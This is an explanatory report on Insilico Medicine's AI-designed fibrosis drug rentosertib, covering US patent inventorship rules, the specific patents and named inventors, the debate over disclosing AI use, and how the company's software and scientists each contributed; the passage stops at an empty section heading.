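# Insilico's AI-designed drug and the human inventors named on its patent

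## The August 2026 report and how patents name inventors

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, used its own AI software to pick the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, and it holds US patents on the result. Patent applicants must name the inventors, and US law accepts only humans as inventors. Lawyers now discuss Insilico's patents as an example of how that rule works when software has done much of the research.

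*MIT Technology Review* discussed Insilico's drug on 21 August 2026. Insilico had announced in a press release that the molecule was "discovered by" its generative AI platform, according to the article's opening as reproduced in The Note's *When AI designs a drug, who gets the credit?* (Generative AI is software that learns from existing examples, here chemical structures, and produces new ones.) But the company's patent application for the same structure listed five people as inventors, including its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, and did not mention AI, according to Le Fil IA's French summary of the article, *Quand une IA conçoit un médicament, à qui revient le mérite ?* (2026).

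One of the people the magazine interviewed was Sarah Korman, the chief business and legal officer of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Alphabet, Google's parent, spun out of its DeepMind laboratory. Isomorphic Labs' profile, *Sarah Korman, PhD, JD*, lists intellectual-property posts at the drug maker Amgen and at the World Intellectual Property Organization. She held that without a human inventor there is no invention and no patent. She had made the same point in 2025 at EmTech MIT, a technology conference. Legal Tech Monitor's *AI at the Speed of Enterprise R&D* (2025) quoted her as telling the audience, "You need a human named as an inventor," and reported that she did not yet know of an AI agent that could generate drugs with no human interaction.

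That last remark matters because if people always take some part, a company can always find somebody to name as an inventor. But a person who types in a request and presses a button has interacted with the software too, and it is doubtful that this would make anyone an inventor.

Ryan Abbott, a lawyer at the firm Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan, was more worried. He had represented the side that wanted an AI system called DABUS recognised as the inventor of a food container, and lost in 2022, when a US appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being. Abbott told the magazine that courts could strike down patents if someone proves that the listed people are not the true inventors, and that the risk is greater where AI played the decisive role. He also argued that denying all protection to AI-generated inventions would slow the development of new treatments, contrary to the purpose of patents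 under the US Constitution. Abbott has campaigned for a change in the law and Korman's employer depends on patents, so both have a stake in the issue. They agree that a drug company needs a human inventor whose role it can defend.

Insilico's way of filing is common across the industry. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* describes companies patenting AI-assisted discoveries and listing the human scientists as inventors. The US Patent Office recently made this easier by treating AI as a tool, much like a calculator, that applicants need not mention. According to Le Fil IA, the leading AI drug discovery companies, including Insilico, still keep people involved in decisions so that their patents remain valid.

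### The drug

"Idiopathic" means that the cause is unknown. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue builds up until the lungs stiffen and breathing becomes increasingly difficult. Insilico Medicine's drug page, *Rentosertib*, lists around five million patients worldwide. Half of them die within roughly two to four years of diagnosis. Two drugs on the market, nintedanib and pirfenidone, can slow the decline but do not reverse it, and many patients stop taking them because of side effects such as nausea and diarrhoea.

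Rentosertib blocks TNIK, a kinase (an enzyme that passes signals inside a cell by attaching phosphate groups to other proteins). TNIK takes part in several signalling pathways that drive scarring and inflammation. Blocking it should ease inflammation and cause fewer of the lung's connective-tissue cells to turn into cells that produce scar tissue. Insilico hopes this will halt or even reverse the disease.

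The best evidence so far comes from a Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, at 22 sites in China. Its 71 participants received either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine's July release, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026), gives the results for forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose, 60 milligrams, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, a difference of nearly 119 millilitres. Even stable capacity would be welcome in this disease. But the trial's main purpose was to check safety, and each of the four groups had only about 18 people. The result justifies a bigger trial but does not establish that the drug works.

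Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in its bigger Phase 3 trial, the stage on which regulators normally base approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and compare a daily dose of rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks. Zhavoronkov told reporters in July that if the drug beats standard care and changes the course of the disease, it will be "the first and only of its kind" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

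The trial also matters for the patents, because hardly anyone pays lawyers to attack a patent on a failed drug. If rentosertib succeeds, competitors will have a reason to examine the list of inventors closely.

### What a patent gives its owner

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention. The state grants it for a limited time, and in return the applicant publishes how to make and use the invention, so that anyone may do so after the patent expires. A patent doesn't include permission to sell the invention, so Insilico would still need drug regulators to approve rentosertib.

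In the United States, as in most countries, a patent normally expires 20 years after the application. Drug companies apply early, often before the first human trial, so they spend much of the 20 years testing a product they cannot yet sell. To make up for part of that time, US law lets them extend the patent on an approved drug by up to five years, but the extended patent cannot last more than 14 years after the approval.

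Most of a patent is the specification, a technical description that must enable a skilled person in the field to make and use the invention. For a drug, it includes chemical structures, synthesis recipes and test results. The patent ends with the claims, numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. (The US statute counts the claims as part of the specification, but lawyers usually speak of the two separately.) A specification may describe hundreds of compounds, but the owner can sue only over what the claims cover. A claim may cover a single compound, a family of related compounds or a way of treating patients.

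These rules don't require an applicant to explain how the discovery was made. The specification must describe the compound well enough for a chemist to make it, whether the idea came from a hunch, an accident or a computer. The absence of AI from Insilico's patent is therefore less odd than it looks beside the press release.

The AI's role can still come up later. If a new compound resembles known ones, the applicant has to show that it was not an obvious next step. IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025), a post on an intellectual property blog, suggests that the use of AI might help there, particularly if the system found unexpected benefits. That argument would be awkward for a company, because an opponent could use evidence that the software found what chemists would have missed to dispute the chemists' place on the patent.

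A drug company's most important patent is the one on the molecule. A claim to the compound covers it no matter who makes it, how they make it, or what disease it treats. A rival can avoid a patent on a manufacturing process by using another process, or a patent on a tablet's coating by changing the coating, but it can't sell a copy of the drug without the molecule. The company can't rely on secrecy to protect the molecule either, because any competent laboratory can work out its structure once the drug is on sale. It can keep its software secret, because it doesn't have to release it. "Everybody patents molecules," Insilico's president, Alex Aliper, says in Verseon's *AI for drug discovery is booming, but who owns the patents?*. "For algorithms, it's a choice."

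The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls strong protection "existential" for life-sciences companies because bringing a treatment to market costs so much. The firm may be expected to say this, since it sells advice on patents, but the reasoning is sound. The developer pays for the trials, including those of drugs that fail, while a generic manufacturer pays for little more than copying the drug that worked.

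Westlaw's *When AI drives discovery* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how inventorship can put a drug patent at risk. A company's researchers carry out the experiments that an AI system tells them to run, and the results match the system's predictions. The drug wins approval in record time, and the company seems to have gained another decade without competition. Then its key patent turns out to be in danger because the people did so little of the thinking. A few months earlier, Korman had not yet seen a case like this in practice. Whether rentosertib is similar depends on what Insilico's scientists contributed, and the company has published a good deal about their part.

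### Inventor, owner and author

Patent law treats inventing a drug, selling it and writing the paper about it as separate roles, though in ordinary speech the "inventor" might be the company that sells the drug or the scientists who wrote the paper.

A patent's owner is whoever holds the right to enforce it. In the United States that right belongs first to the inventors, who can transfer it in writing, and scientists in industry generally sign contracts that give their inventions to their employer. Drug Discovery News' *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery* observes that ownership of an AI-designed molecule is usually the easier matter because contracts settle it. But a contract can only transfer a right that someone already holds, and Managing IP's *Life sciences firms reveal how AI could disrupt patent strategies* notes that neither a company nor a machine can be an inventor under US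 law. Insilico can therefore own every patent on rentosertib, but only through rights that began with human inventors.

Funding a project, running the company or supplying the laboratory does not make someone an inventor. Zhavoronkov therefore qualifies as an inventor only if he contributed to the invention itself, as a junior chemist would have to, and his position as chief executive counts neither for nor against him.

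Journals and scientists set their own rules for who counts as an author of a scientific paper. A person can be named as an author for running animal studies, analysing data or writing the text, without having had the idea that the patent protects. US courts have long accepted this difference. In *In re Katz* (1982), a researcher who had published a paper with two co-authors sought a patent as sole inventor. The researcher explained that the co-authors were students working under direction, and the court held that being named on the paper did not by itself make them inventors. Insilico's scientists described the discovery of rentosertib in *Nature Biotechnology*, and some of the patent's inventors are among the paper's authors, but the two lists need not match.

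The US patent statute, 35 U.S.C. § 100(f), defines an inventor as the individual who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention. If several people made the invention together, the term means "the individuals collectively who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention". The DABUS case depended on the meaning of the word "individuals".

Insilico also uses the word "discovered" in its publicity. In March 2025, in a release announcing the drug's official generic name, Insilico Medicine wrote that the target and the compound "were discovered using generative AI", and in July 2026 that the drug "was discovered and designed through" its platform. "Using" and "through" allow for a person having made the discovery with the software's help, while "discovered by" does not. Courts do not decide inventorship by parsing press releases, and publicity departments do not write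 them with section 100(f) in mind. But if a company tells investors that its AI discovered a drug, a future opponent can quote the statement against it.

An inventor is a natural person who conceived the invention in at least one of the patent's claims, according to a Nixon Peabody law firm alert covered by 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). Courts apply this definition to each claim separately. Conceiving an invention roughly means having the complete idea of it in mind.

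Suppose a patent application has two claims, one to a new compound and one to a way of treating lung disease with it. A chemist worked out the compound, and a physician later thought of using it for that disease. Both should be named as inventors, although the physician had nothing to do with the compound. If the applicant drops the treatment claim before the patent issues, the physician's name has to be removed.

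If a computer program takes the chemist's place, the physician is still an inventor of the treatment and the patent still carries a human name, but perhaps no human conceived the compound. A reader could not tell this from the front page, because a US patent lists all its inventors together without showing who contributed to which claim. A patent with five names on it may therefore have a human inventor for every claim, or it may have a claim that no human conceived.

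The *MIT Technology Review* article therefore raises two questions. The first is whether Insilico could have named its AI as an inventor. In the United States it could not, and Marty Gomez, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, says in the Mondaq podcast *Can AI-Discovered Drugs Be Patented?* that this is one of the few areas of AI inventorship with very clear guidance. The second is whether the people Insilico named are the true inventors of what it claims. Gomez considers the law on this unclear because so much depends on how the scientists worked with the software. *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III*, a commentary on the rentosertib patents by the law firm Steptoe, sets out how each side might argue. A challenger could use Insilico's own account to argue that AI conceived at least the molecule. Insilico could reply that it named every human who took part in the conception, as the law requires.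 Steptoe takes no view on who would win, and no court has ruled on the inventorship of these patents.

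## The rentosertib patents: what they claim, whom they name and what they omit

Insilico holds several US patents that bear on rentosertib, though the press refers to "the patent". They fall into two groups, which differ in their dates, their claims and probably their named inventors. Courts judge inventorship claim by claim, so anyone asking whether Insilico named the right people first has to choose a specific patent and claim.

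A patent family is the set of applications and patents, in any country, that go back to the same first filing. The date of that filing matters because examiners generally ask whether the invention was new and non-obvious on that day.

The older family goes back to 22 February 2019, when Insilico filed a provisional application. The US Patent Office does not examine provisional applications, but the applicant keeps the filing date by filing in full within a year. Insilico filed in full on 20 February 2020, and the application became public that August. *Methods of Inhibiting Kinases* (Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zavoronkovs, 2020), as the application is titled, describes a large class of compounds that block TNIK and a related kinase, MAP4K4. The two patents from this family that matter most for rentosertib are US 11,739,078 (the '078 patent), which claims methods of inhibiting a kinase with such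 compounds, and US 11,795,160 (the '160 patent), which claims compounds.

The newer family dates back to 24 February 2021. The European Patent Office's index entry *Analogs for the Treatment of Disease* (2024) shows that Insilico made further filings in December 2021 and February 2022, and sought protection in the United States, Australia, Canada, China, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Insilico applied for the family's US patents, 11,530,197 and 11,530,199, on 23 February 2022 and received both within ten months, before the '078 and '160 patents issued. The patent database Trea gives the dates and the first inventor on each.

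| US patent | Title | Family goes back to | Issued | First-listed inventor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,530,197 | Analogs for the treatment of disease | February 2021 | 20 December 2022 | Zavoronkovs |
| 11,530,199 | Analogs for the treatment of disease | February 2021 | 20 December 2022 | Zavoronkovs |
| 11,739,078 | Methods of inhibiting kinases | February 2019 | 29 August 2023 | Aliper |
| 11,795,160 | Kinase inhibitors | February 2019 | 24 October 2023 | Aliper |

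US 12,227,493, issued in February 2025, has the same title as the '078 patent and probably belongs to the 2019 family too.

A provisional application does not start the 20-year patent term, so the 2019 family should run until February 2040, not counting any extension. The 2021 family should last a year or two longer. Even one extra year of protection on a successful drug is worth a lot of money, which is one reason companies file again once they have settled on a compound.

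### Who the inventors are

The front page of the 2020 application lists three inventors: Aleksandr Aliper and Vladimir Aladinskiy, both of Moscow, and Aleksandrs Zavoronkovs of Hong Kong. Zavoronkovs is Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, whose name is spelled this way on the company's patents. Aliper is the company's president. *Chemistry42* (Ivanenkov, Zhebrak and colleagues, 2021) introduced the company's software for designing molecules, and all three inventors are among the paper's ten Insilico authors.

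*MIT Technology Review* reported five inventors, so it must have been referring to a different document. The 2021 family is the most likely source, but the coverage does not confirm this because Le Fil IA's summary gives no patent number and names only Zhavoronkov. Trea's *Andrey Kukharenko* lists Kukharenko, also of Moscow, as an inventor on both the '197 and '199 patents, and gives no job title. Trea's *Aleksandr M. Aliper* lists Aliper on a 2024 application with the same title. Three of the five are therefore probably Zhavoronkov, Kukharenko and Aliper. Aladinskiy, who was on the earlier application, may be the fourth, but this is a guess, and the fifth is unconfirmed.

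One patent family lists three inventors and another lists five. The difference is not suspicious, since two more people may have contributed to what the later filings claim.

Insilico's more recent filings are weak evidence that Zhavoronkov is not on the rentosertib patents simply because he is chief executive. IPQwery's *Insilico Medicine IP Limited*, a listing of the company's patents and trademarks, includes twelve applications on drug compounds and their uses that Insilico filed between October 2024 and April 2025. Zhavoronkov is an inventor on none of them, though he is an inventor on both applications on computational methods in the same part of the list. The evidence is weak because the rentosertib patents date from years earlier, when the company may have worked quite differently.

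### Why commentators cite different patents

Steptoe wrote of Insilico's "two patents on that drug", meaning the '160 and '078 patents. IPKat discussed the '197 patent and mentioned neither of the other two. A reader of both might think one of them was mistaken.

Both identifications can be right, because more than one patent can cover the same drug. The confusion arises partly because there is no official list yet. US regulators publish the patents that a drug's maker says cover it when they approve the drug, but rentosertib is still in trials. Searching for the name doesn't help much either, because the drug received its generic name in March 2025, after all the patents in the table had issued. A reader has to compare chemical structures instead. IPKat found the '197 patent by searching public databases, and noted that the *Nature Biotechnology* paper on the drug cites the international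 application from the same family. IPKat writes that one of the patent's compounds, Compound 112, "appears to correspond" to the drug.

Steptoe's commentary covers claims to groups of compounds that include rentosertib, while IPKat's identifies a claim to what seems to be rentosertib alone.

### Genus claims and species claims

A genus claim covers a group of related compounds, and a species claim covers one specific compound within such a group. The terms come from biology, where a genus contains species.

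Chemists define a genus by drawing a skeleton and letting parts of it vary. The skeleton in the 2020 application, Formula A, is a chain of four ring structures. Ring 1 must be aromatic, meaning flat and stable like the ring in benzene. Ring 2 must also be aromatic and contain at least one atom other than carbon, such as nitrogen or oxygen. Similar conditions apply to rings 3 and 4. The connections between some of the rings can vary, and so can the substituents, the small groups of atoms attached to the skeleton.

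The number of compounds that fit such a description grows very quickly. One passage of the application offers 55 choices for a substituent, from a single hydrogen atom to chains of eight carbons, and applies the list to four labelled kinds of position. Filling one position of each kind already allows 55 × 55 × 55 × 55 combinations, or more than nine million, before anyone varies a ring. Nobody has made more than a tiny fraction of these. (The claims that the Patent Office eventually granted may well be narrower than Formula A, since examiners often make applicants cut back.)

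The application adds exclusions when it claims the compounds themselves rather than methods of using them. One rules out any compound whose four rings are, in order, phenyl, furanyl, imidazolyl and phenyl. Applicants usually write such exclusions to avoid claiming compounds that somebody else has already described. No one can patent a known compound again, but a new way of using it may still be patentable, so a method claim can be broader.

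Claim 5 of the '197 patent, by contrast, covers only Compound 112, so a rival's compound with a different structure would fall outside the claim's literal scope.

Companies want both kinds of claim because a genus claim covers more compounds, while a species claim is harder to invalidate. If a competitor swaps one of rentosertib's substituents for another that works equally well, the species claim probably won't cover the new compound, but a genus claim might. However, a single older compound that falls within the genus can make the whole claim invalid, and the owner must have taught readers how to make and use the group across its full breadth. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down claims to an entire class of antibodies because Amgen had not taught scientists how to make and use all of them. The species claim is much harder to attack on these grounds if Compound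 112 was new and the patent contains a recipe for it.

An earlier disclosure of a broad group of compounds (a genus) does not ordinarily prevent a later patent on a specific compound within that group (a species). A single formula can cover millions of compounds without describing each one individually, so Insilico could file on a broad group in 2019 and still claim individual compounds in 2021.

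The difference between claiming a genus and claiming a species also affects who counts as an inventor. If a chemist thought of the four-ring skeleton and decided which parts may vary, and a program later proposed the exact combination that became the drug, the chemist would have a good case for being an inventor of the genus and a weaker one for the species. Or the program might first propose one promising compound, and the chemist might then work out which changes it would tolerate. A court could therefore treat the '160 and '197 patents differently even if both named the same people.

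### What Insilico put in, and what it left out

Much of the '197 patent describes laboratory work. According to IPKat, it contains a detailed synthesis of Compound 112 and test results. Insilico's scientists measured how well the compounds blocked TNIK and MAP4K4. They exposed compounds to human liver microsomes, fragments of liver cells containing enzymes that break down drugs, to see how long the compounds would last. They also tested for effects on scarring in cells and in animals with lung and skin fibrosis. Compound 112 did well in the microsome test and at blocking TNIK.

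The patent describes how to make Compound 112 and how it performed, but not how anyone arrived at it or the other structures. IPKat found no description of a discovery strategy or a screening method.

The 2020 application treats the target similarly. Its background section gives biological reasons for blocking TNIK, most of which concern cancer. The kinase helps to activate a signalling pathway that is often overactive in tumours, and the inventors describe TNIK as an attractive target in colorectal cancer. The section links TNIK to fibrosis through a process in which cells lining an organ change into a more mobile type, which contributes to both the spread of cancer and scarring. The section does not explain who or what chose TNIK over other possible targets.

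Neither omission breaks the rules. Under the enablement requirement of 35 U.S.C. § 112(a), a patent must teach a skilled person how to make and use the invention, but it does not have to explain how the invention was discovered. The skilled person may need to do some routine experimenting, but not so much that it amounts to a research project.

A chemist working from the '197 patent needs starting materials, reaction conditions and some idea of what the product is for. Knowing that a generative model proposed the structure would not help, and having the software would not help much either, since a second run might well produce different molecules. The "making" in the statute refers to making the compound, which anyone should be able to do once the patent expires, without repeating the discovery.

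The Patent Office granted the '197 patent without an account of the discovery, which IPKat regards as normal for a small-molecule patent. Insilico filed the 2020 application and the applications for the '197 and '199 patents before the US appeals court ruled in the DABUS case in August 2022, and well before the Patent Office issued any guidance on inventions that people make with AI. The drafters therefore seem unlikely to have left AI out in response to the ruling or the guidance, though they could have anticipated the problem.

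### Whether to disclose the use of AI

An applicant may still describe how an invention was discovered, and IPKat suggests that doing so might have helped Insilico, especially in Europe, where the reasoning behind an invention matters more to a patent's validity. If the company could show why its models predicted that a whole group of compounds would work, it might have supported a broader claim than the laboratory results alone could justify.

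There are more arguments against describing the software's work than for it. The most direct is that a description gives an opponent material for challenging the human inventors. It may also make the compound look obvious. If a standard program finds a molecule quickly, a challenger can argue that any competent chemist with the program would have found it. IPKat adds a less familiar risk, which is that an applicant who describes its workflow could reveal that it has been infringing another company's patents on AI methods. IPKat's example is the patents on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's software for predicting protein structures.

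Applicants may also worry about competitors. Quinn (2026), in *AI and Drug Patents*, discusses "super-fast followers", companies that can quickly analyse a newly published invention and pursue related drug candidates and patents of their own. The Patent Office normally publishes applications 18 months after the first filing, usually years before a drug reaches the market. An applicant has to disclose the compound, but need not disclose the method that would help a follower find the next one.

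For Insilico, silence in the patent bought less than it might have. In 2024 its scientists described the use of AI in *Nature Biotechnology*, and the company has advertised it ever since, so an opponent would only have to read the journal. IPKat's explanation is that Insilico wants large drug companies as partners and gains from publishing its successes, whereas a traditional drug company has little to gain by explaining its methods. This seems right. It also means that the patent can't fairly be called an attempt to hide the AI from the world, whatever one thinks of leaving it out. (Deliberately deceiving the Patent Office would be a different matter, with its own penalties.)

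Lawyers now advise companies to document how their inventions were made, even if they don't publish the account. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* (2026) recommends detailed records of how each inventor contributed to the conception of the invention. A company that follows this advice will have evidence for a court, but if it keeps the records private, the public will see only the inventors' names.

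### Should AI drug companies have to disclose their methods?

Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke University, thinks this omission is harmful. In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, Rai collected drug patents that companies had probably derived with AI and found that they contained "virtually nothing" about how the companies had used it. Rai suspects that applicants fear disclosure would endanger their patents. AI can easily produce untested ideas, and an examiner who doesn't know how an applicant used it can't tell careful work from a rush to claim whatever the software produced.

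Rai and Janet Freilich, another legal scholar, examined the quality of such patents in the journal *Science*. *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (Hughes, 2025) describes their method and disputes their conclusions. Freilich and Rai identified more than 100 companies that market themselves as AI drug developers and examined 77 of their compound patents. They matched each with a patent from a non-AI company in the same size class that used the same law firm and had filed within two years.

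The AI companies' patents contained less biological testing. Only 23% included experiments in living animals, against 47% of the comparison patents, and 12% included studies of how the body absorbs, processes and tolerates a drug, against 26%. Freilich and Rai concluded that AI companies tend to patent molecules too early. They feared that such patents would deter other developers from pursuing promising compounds while the owners struggled to find partners for molecules with so little data. As one remedy, they proposed requiring AI companies to disclose their computational methods and results and, where they have no animal data, to offer other evidence that a compound is viable.

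Hughes, a regular IPKat author, replied that the law already requires evidence that an invention works and has never required that evidence to come from animals. More than half of the comparison patents had no animal data either. A test on human cells can be more informative than a test on a mouse whose disease only loosely resembles the human disease. Hughes also doubted that companies would pay for patents on compounds they did not plan to develop, and pointed out that a potential partner examines a company's unpublished data as well as its patents. Leaving results out can be shrewd, because a successful dose or formulation may support a separate patent later.

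On the animal data, Hughes has the stronger argument. Freilich and Rai acknowledged that the figures show only that AI companies file with different data, not that they file earlier. The '197 patent also does not fit the worrying pattern, since it reports animal studies of both lung and skin fibrosis.

But Hughes's reply does not fully answer the case for disclosure. Rai's essay is also concerned with who or what thought of a compound, and an examiner cannot learn that from evidence that the compound works. Still, a workable disclosure rule would be hard to write. Large drug companies also use AI, both their own and their partners', and because they need not mention it, Freilich and Rai could not tell how much AI had contributed to the comparison patents. A rule that applied only to firms calling themselves AI companies would miss those competitors, and firms could avoid it by dropping the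 label. If the rule covered every firm, it would have to specify which uses count, since they range from designing a molecule to searching the literature.

As long as applicants believe that describing the AI's role could lose them the patent, a duty to disclose it will, on its own, encourage them to say as little as possible. Rai suggests that applicants who report high-quality use of AI could receive a safe harbour, which would protect them against challenges to inventorship and obviousness. This is more promising than compulsion alone, but examiners would have to judge what high-quality use is, and Rai accepts that the standard would vary by industry.

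### Insilico's patents on the software itself

Insilico does write about AI in its patents when AI is the invention. IPKat cites US 11,403,521 as an example of the company's patents on its platform. Trea's *Yan Ivanenkov* lists two more, US 11,593,660 and US 11,893,498, that involve a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress examples, such as molecules, into short strings of numbers and to rebuild them. A user can then feed in new numbers to get new molecules. Trea's *Daniil Polykovskiy* includes another, US 12,293,809, which issued in May 2025 and whose title begins "Workflow for generating compounds with biological activity".

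An application that Insilico filed in April 2025, listed by IPQwery, is more explicit. It describes training a language model on a large body of molecular data, then training it further to generate the three-dimensional structure of a molecule that fits into a pocket on a target protein. It lists six inventors, including Zhavoronkov.

The enablement requirement explains the difference. Here the invention is the method of generating molecules, so the applicant has to teach a skilled programmer how to carry it out. An applicant for a compound patent can leave that information out.

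Some of the same people appear on both kinds of patent. Aliper is the first-listed inventor on the two autoencoder patents and on the '078 and '160 patents. Devising the algorithm is a good reason to be named on a software patent, but being named on a patent for a molecule requires a different reason, because the invention is the compound. The software patents describe what Insilico's programs can do in general. An opponent might quote them to show that the programs can generate drug-like molecules by themselves, but they don't establish what the programs did for rentosertib or what the scientists did with the results.

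## What the software did and what the scientists did

The fullest public account of how Insilico found rentosertib is its scientists' March 2024 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes programs that ranked genes and generated molecules, and people who set the requirements and decided which molecules to make. It is less clear about how the company got from its first promising compounds to rentosertib, the step that matters most for the patents.

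Most of the paper's 30 authors worked for Insilico, which sells both programs, and they present the project as a demonstration of what the software can do. They had little reason to exaggerate the role people played, so they are probably right when they report that a person made a choice.

### Choosing the target

People decided what to look for. Zhavoronkov told Buntz (2024), in *How Insilico Medicine’s AI identified a new IPF drug target*, that the company wanted a target involved in both disease and ageing. Fibrosis suited that aim because it is closely associated with ageing.

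The scientists gave PandaOmics, Insilico's target-finding program, 15 public datasets from studies of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, 11 from lung tissue and four from blood. PandaOmics combines such data with a much larger store of its own. *Hallmarks of aging-based dual-purpose disease and age-associated targets* (2022), by Pun and colleagues, reports that this store held about 1.9 trillion data points from more than 10 million biological samples, and more than 40 million documents, including papers, patents, grants and trial results.

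PandaOmics scores each gene in several ways. One score is high if the gene's activity differs strongly between diseased and healthy tissue. Another comes from random walks through a network that links genes and diseases, and is high if the walks often place the gene close to the disease. A third uses matrix factorisation, a technique that shopping sites use to guess what customers will like from what similar customers bought, to guess at unreported links between genes and diseases. To test these methods, Insilico trained its models on data published before a certain date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards.

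PandaOmics also has filters that let users refine the list to suit their research goals, according to *Identification of Therapeutic Targets for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Using PandaOmics*. For this project, the scientists restricted the search to kinases and filtered for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule could plausibly block. TNIK ranked first among the five top candidates. Ren and colleagues write that they identified it "unbiasedly", but this can only be true within the limits they had set, because TNIK was ranked against other fairly new, druggable kinases rather than all human genes.

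Ren and colleagues write that TNIK "was thus selected by the AI algorithm", while Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, told Buntz that "we made the decision to pursue TNIK" based on the AI analysis. Both accounts can be true, because the program ranked TNIK first and people committed the company to it, although nobody had shown that blocking TNIK would help patients with this disease.

But other researchers had already developed TNIK inhibitors against cancer. In 2014, one group reported that the inhibitor KY-05009 suppressed a change in lung cancer cells that also contributes to scarring. A well-read biologist might have linked TNIK to idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without PandaOmics, though apparently no one had pursued it as a target for the disease.

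### Setting the requirements for the molecule

Kinases take phosphate groups from ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and attach them to other proteins. ATP sits in a pocket in the kinase during the transfer, so a drug that fills the pocket can stop the kinase from working. Insilico's scientists chose this pocket in TNIK as the binding site for their molecule. It was a conventional choice, as many kinase drugs work this way. Other researchers had already published crystal structures of TNIK that show the pocket's shape.

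The scientists then specified a pharmacophore, a pattern of binding features that a molecule must have. Theirs had two points:

- One part of the molecule had to form a hydrogen bond, a weak attraction, with an amino acid called Cys108 in the "hinge" of the kinase.
- Another part had to be hydrophobic (water-repelling) and sit near Met105, the "gatekeeper" amino acid at the entrance to a cavity at the back of the pocket.

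The hydrophobic point was meant to make the drug selective. ATP pockets are similar from one kinase to the next, so a drug that fills only the pocket may block many kinases other than its target. The neighbouring cavities vary more, so a molecule that reaches into one is less likely to block other kinases.

Rentosertib appears to meet both requirements. In a computer prediction of how the drug binds, not a crystal structure, an oxygen atom in the molecule bonds with Cys108, and a ring carrying a fluorine atom reaches deep into the back cavity. According to Ren and colleagues, no other known TNIK inhibitor interacts with the cavity in this way. A distinctive feature of the drug therefore came from a requirement that people set.

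But a two-point pharmacophore specifies neither the molecule's rings nor the links between them, so an enormous number of structures could satisfy it. Using the back cavity to gain selectivity was also a published strategy for kinase drugs in general. Whether setting such requirements counts as inventing the compound is a legal question for a later section.

### How Chemistry42 generates and scores structures

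In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Ivanenkov and colleagues explain how Chemistry42 works. By then the software had more than 40 generative models, compared with the 30 that Insilico ran for rentosertib.

A user uploads the structure of the target protein, then picks a pocket or accepts one the software suggests. The user can also add a pharmacophore by hand or have the software create one. The user sets acceptable ranges for properties such as molecular weight, and how much each score counts. An automatic option fills in all the settings. For rentosertib, Ren and colleagues state that they chose the pocket themselves, but they describe the property ranges only as "predefined", so it is unclear whether a chemist considered each one or accepted the defaults.

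The models then generate structures in parallel. Some write a molecule as a string of characters, much as a language model writes text, while others build it as a network of atoms and bonds or as a three-dimensional object. Their methods also differ. Evolutionary algorithms, for instance, vary existing structures and keep the better ones.

Chemistry42 next applies more than 460 rules to remove molecules likely to be unstable, reactive or toxic. It scores the rest for novelty and for how easy they would be to make, which it estimates partly by checking whether a chemist could assemble them from a set of about 200,000 common building blocks. It also works out what shapes each molecule can take, whether any match the pharmacophore, and how tightly the molecule should bind in the pocket.

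The scores go back to the generative models, which adjust to produce more structures like the high-scoring ones, a process called reinforcement learning. In the rentosertib project, the models also shared their structures and scores with each other. A run usually stops improving after about 72 hours. The user can follow its progress but does not have to choose or draw any molecules during the run. At the end, the software ranks the results and the user decides which to make.

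Ivanenkov and colleagues also estimate how much the user's skill matters. They write that a "mediocre user" can get one to five new molecules worth making from the first run, and an advanced user 10 to 20. Both sides in a patent dispute could use this estimate, because expertise improves the results but someone without much of it can still get molecules worth making.

An earlier project on another kinase, CDK20, gives an idea of how much selecting people do. Chemistry42 generated 8,918 molecules. Insilico's scientists used software to predict how these would fit the protein, reviewed the results and kept 54 molecules. They chose seven of those for synthesis, and one became the starting point for a second run, in which they told the software to keep the molecule's central ring system and vary the groups attached to it. They shortlisted six of the new structures, and the best bound CDK20 about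 40 times more tightly than the starting compound. The software did much of the redesign as well as the first design in this project, and it may have done the same for rentosertib.

### From the first compounds to rentosertib

Ren and colleagues do not report how many structures Chemistry42 generated for TNIK. They chose which ones to synthesize based on how new they were, how easy they would be to make and how suitable they looked as medicines. Zhavoronkov told Buntz that the company made and tested fewer than 80 compounds to find its lead compound. That is a small number for a drug project, which suggests that the generated structures were good starting points.

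In the first rounds of testing, several compounds blocked TNIK at very low concentrations, but they would have made poor drugs. Human and mouse liver material broke them down quickly, and they hardly dissolved. They also blocked cytochrome P450 enzymes, which the body uses to clear many other medicines, so they might have caused dangerous interactions.

The project then entered lead optimisation, the stage in which chemists change a promising compound to fix its faults while keeping its effect on the target. The scientists prioritised improving how the body would absorb, distribute, break down and excrete the compound. Ren and colleagues write that this stage "resulted in" rentosertib. Insilico had the drug tested against 430 kinases and followed up the 42 it affected most. Of these, it blocked TNIK most strongly.

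The laboratory results plainly shaped the drug. Chemistry42 filtered for drug-like properties, but its early compounds fell short on several of those properties when people made and tested them. The scientists used these experiments to learn what was wrong and decide what to improve. The paper's main text does not explain who or what worked out the structural changes.

### Did the software output rentosertib's exact structure?

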